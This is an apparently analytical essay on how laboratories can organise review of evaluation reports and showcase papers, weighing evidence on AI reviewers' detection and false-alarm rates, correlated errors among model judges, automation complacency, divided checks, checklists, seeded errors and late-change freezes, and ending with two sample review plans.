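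The detection rate was much lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which took 174 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and traced each bug back to the change that introduced it. The best agents found only about a third of the bugs, mostly because they used older models. GPT-5 mini found about 34% of the bugs in this test, and 33% of those that had got past reviewers in the test by Yang and colleagues. Models have improved quickly since then. On all of the open-source bugs, the best detection rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July.

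### False alarms

A program that flagged every sentence would detect every error but be useless. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and found 71 seeded errors. Many of the other 441 comments may have pointed to real problems in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked the comments on their unaltered papers and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly false. Skepthical made about seven comments on each unaltered astrophysics paper, and 3% of them were false. If that is right, an author would get only about one false alarm in every five papers.

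But it may be too good, because panels of language models judged the comments on citations and on general issues, such as contradictions within a paper. Comments on mathematics, which the researchers checked with algebra software, were false far more often: 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Models may be worse at mathematics than at spotting inconsistencies, or the software may have rejected mistaken comments that a panel of models would have accepted.

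Users of OpenAIReview cast 407 votes in favour of its comments and 283 against. A model that sorted the negative votes attributed 38.5% of them to false alarms and 17.3% to trivial complaints. Only 2.5% of comments received any vote, so these figures may not represent the typical comment.

False alarms do the most damage when anyone can send them to other people to investigate. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports confirmed as real bugs below 5%. In this case, automated checking made the maintainers' workload worse by giving them more reports to investigate.

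An automated checker can raise few false alarms and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged it only by the quality of its comments would think it was working well.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

If one AI reviewer misses 30% of errors, a laboratory could add several more AI reviewers for a few dollars. Whether this helps depends on how often they miss the same errors, as it does with human reviewers.

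*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. But this analysis covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model would correct another.

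Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges are each wrong on 8% of questions, both are wrong on 0.64%. Multiplying by 7.7 gives about 5%, so of every eight questions the first judge gets wrong, the second gets only about three right.

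This greatly reduces the value of a large panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related. To estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as k overlapping ones, Kohli used the formula:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here, r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always make the same errors. With nine judges and r = 0.39, the result is 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli treated the majority choice of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable interpretations of ambiguous sentences.

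However, these panels voted, whereas a model searching a document for errors can help by finding one that all the others miss. In OpenAIReview, six models together found 83.3% of the errors that Nguyen and colleagues had seeded, compared with 71.6% for the best one. If the models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 99%. Similarly, all of Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, which is much better than 71. Their misses still clearly overlapped, since independent systems with the same detection rates would almost certainly have found all 100.

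The extra reviewer should probably be a different model. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

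Using checkers with different methods may matter more than using models from different companies. Skepthical, which always retrieved the cited papers, was the best system at finding wrong citations. Claude Code, which wrote its own programs to check calculations, was the best at finding wrong numbers. Both used Claude, though Skepthical also used models from OpenAI and Google, yet the correlation between what they found on these errors was only about 0.04. Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 27%. Because their misses were almost independent, the two together would find about 60%.

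Agreement among models is also weak evidence that a reported error is real, and when the claim can be tested, a single test is more useful than many more opinions. *Refute-or-Promote* describes how more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

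Overlapping errors are a particular concern for laboratories, which may use their own models both to do the work and to check it. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It counted a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

### People who check after a machine

Even a good automated checker might do harm if the people after it become careless. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues tested this by asking 42 students to search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked. The researchers used blurred images to track each student's search, as in Cymek's letter-search experiment.

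The boards had 96 defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while students working alone found 4.2.

The two groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. The researchers suggest that students with the robot were looking without really paying attention. If so, a laboratory can't use the time reviewers keep a document open to judge whether they have become careless.

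The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The comparison rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The robot was also a prop that didn't actually inspect the boards, though it was a reasonable imitation of a very good checker, since the students saw it mark every defect for about an hour before it missed any.

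The robot also helped far more than it harmed. It marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, each student and the robot together found about 98% of the defects, compared with roughly 80% for a student working alone. If the students had paid full attention, the combined figure would have been 99%. Their lost attention would matter much more if the few defects the robot missed were the most serious ones.

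An AI reviewer can also influence where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. For some programs, the developers started with a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). Developers given this review kept 89% of the issues it raised and focused mostly on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems than developers who started without one, but they didn't find a larger number of serious problems.

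The reviewers didn't save any time either, because they had to read and check ChatGPT's comments. They saved no time even when the researchers secretly replaced its review with one that listed every seeded problem. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would probably flag more of the serious problems. But reviewers who look mainly at what the model flags will still tend to miss whatever it misses, so their review adds less than it would if they had read the code first.

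People don't seem to review something less carefully merely because they think an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) labelled parts of some human-written code as the work of a fictional AI tool and tracked reviewers' eyes. The reviewers spent more time on the labelled code and scrutinized it no less. Unlike the robot's marks and ChatGPT's comments, the label gave people no reason to think that much of the checking was already done.

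## Ways to organise review and the evidence for each

Reviewers who start from an AI's comments tend to look where the AI looked, and reviewers with similar training tend to look in the same places as each other. A manager can change this without adding people by deciding where each reviewer looks. Some experimental evidence supports this and several other easy changes, though hardly any of it comes from AI laboratories.

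### Giving each person a different check

Suppose five people have an hour each to review an evaluation report that needs five kinds of check: the numbers against the test results, the charts against the numbers, the test set-up, the references, and whether the conclusions follow. Each person could spend twelve minutes on every kind, or the full hour on one.

Suppose five reviewers have an hour each to do five kinds of check. The figures here are assumptions, chosen only to compare two ways of dividing the work. A reviewer finds 90% of the errors of one kind in a full hour, and 30% in twelve minutes. Each kind has equally many errors, and reviewers miss them independently. If each reviewer does a different kind of check, the team finds 90% of the errors. If all five do every check, spending twelve minutes on each, they find 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If they check less carefully because four colleagues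 are checking the same things, and each finds only 20% in twelve minutes, the team finds 67%.

| Arrangement (assumed figures) | All five do their part | One does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks everything, full effort | 83% | 76% |
| Everyone checks everything, reduced effort | 67% | 59% |
| Each person has one check | 90% | 72% |

If every reviewer makes a full effort, dividing the checks among them gains only seven points, and even that assumes one long look catches more than five short looks by different people. The gain is much larger if people get careless when they share a check, because the person assigned the charts can't rely on a colleague to check them. Dividing the work also makes someone responsible for the references. But if the person assigned the charts forgets to check them, every chart error gets through, so someone has to make sure each check is done.

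In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a document as one of the people who will later use it. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, tested this with professional developers at NASA in 1994 and 1995. The developers reviewed descriptions of what a program had to do, which the researchers had seeded with errors. One 17-page description, of a cash machine, contained 29 errors. Some developers read as testers and wrote a test for every requirement, some read as designers and drafted a design, and the rest read as users and wrote a manual. Someone who has to write a test will probably notice if a requirement doesn't give the units.

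The developers worked alone, and the researchers later combined their lists into simulated teams of three, with one reader of each kind. In 1995, teams using the new method found 62% of the errors in general documents such as the cash machine's, compared with 48% for teams using their usual method. On NASA's own flight documents, the figures were 85% and 79%. Both differences were statistically significant. In the 1994 pilot, teams using the new method also found more of the errors in the general documents (53% against 44%), but that difference was significant only at the looser 10% level, and there was hardly any difference on NASA's own documents.

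Most of the improvement on the general documents probably came from individual readers finding more errors (32%, up from 25%) rather than from the division of labour. If three readers missed errors independently, that increase alone would raise a team's rate from 57% to 69%, a gain of about 12 points. The actual gain was 14, which leaves only two or three points for reduced overlap. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because everyone used their usual method on Monday and the new one on Wednesday.

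Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested the central assumption that people reading from different perspectives find different errors. They gave 30 master's students the cash machine document and another of Basili's documents, with ten students reading from each perspective. The three groups did not find significantly different errors. Perhaps perspective-based reading helps mainly because writing a test or a manual forces people to read actively.

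This is weak evidence against strictly divided checks, because the testers and designers all read the same pages, whereas looking up references and measuring bars have almost nothing in common. A 1995 experiment in Maryland is a closer match, because each reviewer was told to look for a particular class of error. According to Regnell and colleagues' summary, these reviewers found more errors in their assigned classes and about as many in the others. The result was the same with 18 professionals at Lucent, but not with 30 participants in Bari.

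Regnell and colleagues describe nine earlier experiments on giving reviewers different perspectives to read from. Five favoured the method, two found no benefit, one was mixed, and one only compared two versions of it. Dividing checks among reviewers in this way therefore has moderately good support. It takes some planning and can be slow. In one of the nine experiments, reviewers with assigned perspectives found more errors in total but fewer per hour.

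### Checklists and reminders

A checklist is meant to help reviewers who are able to find an error but don't think to look for it. But a general checklist may do very little. In both the Maryland and Bari experiments, reviewers with a checklist found no more errors than reviewers with no instructions.

A form that requires an answer to each question seems to work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each took a short online course and then checked one manuscript using a tool called COBPeer. They answered yes-or-no questions on each of eight areas of CONSORT, a standard list of what such reports should contain. They also checked whether the main outcome in the manuscript matched the one registered for the trial,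 because some researchers switch to a more flattering outcome.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the junior researchers' answers with the journals' reviews of the same manuscripts, using the judgement of experienced researchers as the standard. The junior researchers flagged 86% of the incompletely reported areas, while the journals' reviewers between them flagged 20%. For switched outcomes, the figures were 61% and 11%.

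The junior researchers also raised more false alarms. They flagged 39% of the areas that were adequately reported, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers, and wrongly reported a switched outcome 23% of the time, compared with 2%. In a set of 100 areas, half of them incomplete, the junior researchers would find 43 real gaps and raise about 20 false alarms. The journals' reviewers would find ten gaps and raise about 12 false alarms, so their comments would not help identify which areas were incomplete.

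Some of these false alarms arose because the tool counted an area as incomplete if even one detail was missing, while the experienced researchers objected only to gaps that would seriously hinder someone using the results. An author can usually settle such a complaint in a minute by pointing to the right paragraph.

The comparison is unfair to the journals' reviewers, who weren't asked to check these nine points and had the rest of the paper to think about. It also wasn't randomised and can't separate the effects of the course, the form and the narrow task. But the difference between 86% and 20% is very large, and Chauvin and colleagues asked the junior researchers to take no more than half an hour, although they didn't time them.

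A reminder alone did much less in two randomised trials at seven medical journals. In CONSORT-PR, journals emailed some reviewers asking them to check whether a manuscript adequately reported ten important items. The published articles then reported an average of 69.3% of the items adequately, compared with 66.6% when reviewers got no email. The true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.6 points worse to 8.0 points better. SPIRIT-PR did the same for published plans of trials, and the averages were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.

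The reminded reviewers may still have found more gaps. The trials measured the published articles, so a reviewer could have pointed out a missing item that the author then failed to add. The COBPeer study measured what reviewers flagged, not whether anyone fixed it. Still, the trials are a reason not to expect every reminder to work as well as the security instruction in *Less is More*. Reviewers can easily ignore a ten-item email but can't submit a form without answering its questions, so a laboratory should probably ask for an answer to each item and then make sure the author deals with any gaps the reviewer flags.

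### Seeded errors as a routine test

Reviewers rarely learn how much they miss. Airports address this by showing baggage screeners false threats. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners notice something suspicious, they press a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was false.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million images of false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the false threats were also more likely to catch the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had about 1.5 times the odds of success in a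 covert test. For a screener with the average success rate of 79%, odds 1.5 times as high would mean a rate of about 85%.

This is good evidence that people who are better at finding artificial errors are also better at finding real ones, at least in baggage. But screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items, so the first percentage can't be used directly as an estimate of the second. Some of the false images looked unrealistic, and screeners may have come to recognise others.

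Comparing individual screeners with even moderate reliability took about 100 images per screener, and more would be needed before penalising anyone. No reviewer at a laboratory will see 100 seeded errors in a few months. If a reviewer finds five out of ten seeded errors, their true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A laboratory could learn more by pooling results from many documents to judge its review process instead of ranking its staff.

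Seeding might also make people better at finding errors, because people often miss things they rarely encounter. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. They sometimes added images that always contained a target, followed by feedback. In one experiment, the added images raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

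The added images only helped students find the kinds of target that appeared in them. When students were looking for both a T and an O, but only one appeared in the added images, they got no better at finding the other. Reviewers who regularly see deliberately planted wrong numbers may therefore get better at spotting wrong numbers but no better at noticing that a safety test is missing. The added images also made up a quarter of all the images in that experiment, far more than the 2.9% of bags with false threats at the airport.

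Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether seeding is a better use of time than a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched each image for an imitation tumour and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person searched each image at first, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, so the workload was the same. People found more targets with the extra images but also raised more false alarms, and they were about equally good at telling targets from harmless shapes in both arrangements. With only seven pairs of first readers, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either arrangement.

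Chen and Howe describe two studies in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made professional baggage screeners and cervical cancer screeners more accurate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only such bursts helped people find rare targets, though they also increased false alarms. Having two people search together was one of the six that failed, although Becker and colleagues cite another study in which it worked.

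There is good evidence that seeding works as a way to measure review, but weaker evidence that it improves review. Someone has to spend an hour or two inventing believable errors and later remove them all. The errors should go into a separate review copy, not the master file, because otherwise the laboratory will eventually publish one.

### Reading separately before talking

When reviewers read separately, they can't take a colleague's silence as reassurance or all follow the first person's comment to the same place. The results of the rail-control experiment by McMullan and colleagues favoured separate reading. Regnell and colleagues list three experiments in which team members read alone and then met, and the meeting didn't raise the number of errors found in any of them. Teams noticed some new errors in the meetings but lost about as many that a member had already found.

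Fagan's inspectors, in contrast, found most of their errors in the meeting, where one of them talked through every line of the program. These later meetings mainly collected what people had already found. A laboratory can keep a short meeting for settling disagreements, as long as everyone hands in a list first and nobody drops an item without a reason. This adds almost no work apart from some duplicated comments, and capture-recapture estimates require separate lists anyway.

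Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires double-checking, raises the same issue. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, forbids acting on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027.

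The word "separately" seems to rule out a single joint check that two people sign, but the article doesn't forbid the second person from knowing the first person's answer. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, says that one of the two can be the person operating the system, and that automatically logging each verification could be enough. So the second person could apparently see "match confirmed", glance at the two faces and click. A court might interpret the rule more strictly, but its wording doesn't clearly require the two verifications to be independent. In the Sydney hospital, where policy did require independent checks, nurses carried them out for only 1% of the doses.

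### Recording what each person checked

An approval usually records only a name and a date. A more useful one would be "I compared all 14 bars with the results file from Tuesday; 13 match, and I haven't checked the error bars". This takes a few minutes to write, and the next person can see what nobody has checked yet. It also reduces loafing, because people loaf less when others can see what they did.

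No experiment cited here compares detailed sign-offs with simple approvals. The closest evidence is from COBPeer, which records an answer for every item but also changed several other things at once. Reviewers can also tick boxes without looking. One safeguard is to ask for something they can only know by checking, such as the value in the results file, instead of a "yes".

### Late changes

Reviewers cannot catch an error that someone adds after the review, which may be what happened with the GPT-5 charts. Adding reviewers, dividing the checks among them or asking for better sign-offs would not help catch such an error.

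The simplest remedy is a freeze, a time after which nobody changes the document without permission. A program can compare the final file with the approved one and list every difference, and whoever checked the affected chart or number then checks it again. Fagan had a similar rule that heavily changed material should be inspected again. Neither he nor anyone else discussed here tested such a rule by experiment, but the case for it is strong even without one. People often have good reasons for late changes, including correcting errors, so a freeze should slow changes down without preventing them.

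### A review plan for an evaluation report

Suppose a laboratory has a 30-page report on a new model's test results, a coordinator, and five people who can help with the review. The hours below are guesses.

| Step | Total hours | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A program compares every number and chart with the results files | 1 | Judgement |
| Four named reviewers each take one check: numbers and charts, test set-up, conclusions, or omissions | 8 | Experiments on divided reading, with mixed results |
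| Each answers written questions about that check and lists any other errors they notice | Included above | The COBPeer study, which was not randomised |
| They hand in their lists before seeing anyone else's | None | Experiments on separate checking and on meetings |
| A fifth person repeats the numbers-and-charts check on part of the report | 1 | Judgement |
| The coordinator tells each reviewer what they caught and missed | 1 | Laboratory experiments on individual feedback |
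| The coordinator follows up every comment, freezes the report and has late changes rechecked | 2 | Judgement |

Meta's experiment also gives some support for naming the reviewers, but it showed faster reviews and did not measure errors. Reviewers should know from the start that they will get individual feedback, because expecting it kept people working in Cymek's experiment. A few errors planted deliberately in the review copy would give the coordinator something definite to report.

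The person who checks the test set-up should read some of the tasks the model passed as well as some it failed, because tests that are too lenient don't show up among the failures. The person looking for omissions should start from a list of the planned tests, written before anyone saw the results. This advice is also a matter of judgement, but a missing test is hard to notice in a report that doesn't mention it.

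The whole plan takes about 13 hours. A laboratory with only three hours could keep the program, one named reviewer for the conclusions, and the recheck of late changes. It would then rely mostly on judgement, because the steps with the best experimental support need several people.

### A review plan for a showcase paper

A showcase paper needs a somewhat different plan, because reviewers tend to go easier on a positive result.

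1. Before anyone scores the model, someone confirms that the test problems have solutions. This step rests on judgement, but a short program would have caught Apple's impossible river crossings.
2. Two people from outside the project read the methods with the main result removed, and write down their objections before they see it. Emerson's experiment with positive and neutral results suggests that this should help, though it didn't test hiding the result.
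3. One of them then spends a day assuming that the result is wrong and trying to find out why, and re-runs a small part of the work if possible. This is a judgement too, and the most expensive step.
4. A program looks up every reference, and an author opens each one that it can't find, since some of those will be real. The audits of published papers support this step.
5. An AI reviewer comments after the people have handed in their own lists, so that it can't steer where they look. Nobody in the experiments on AI reviewers tested whether this order works best.
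6. The laboratory freezes the paper and any slides the day before they go out, and has later changes rechecked. This rests on judgement.

Before a livestream, somebody who didn't make the slides should open the exact file the presenters will use and compare each bar in the charts with its label. If they find a mistake ten minutes before the start, it may be too late to correct it, but the presenters can still leave out the slide.
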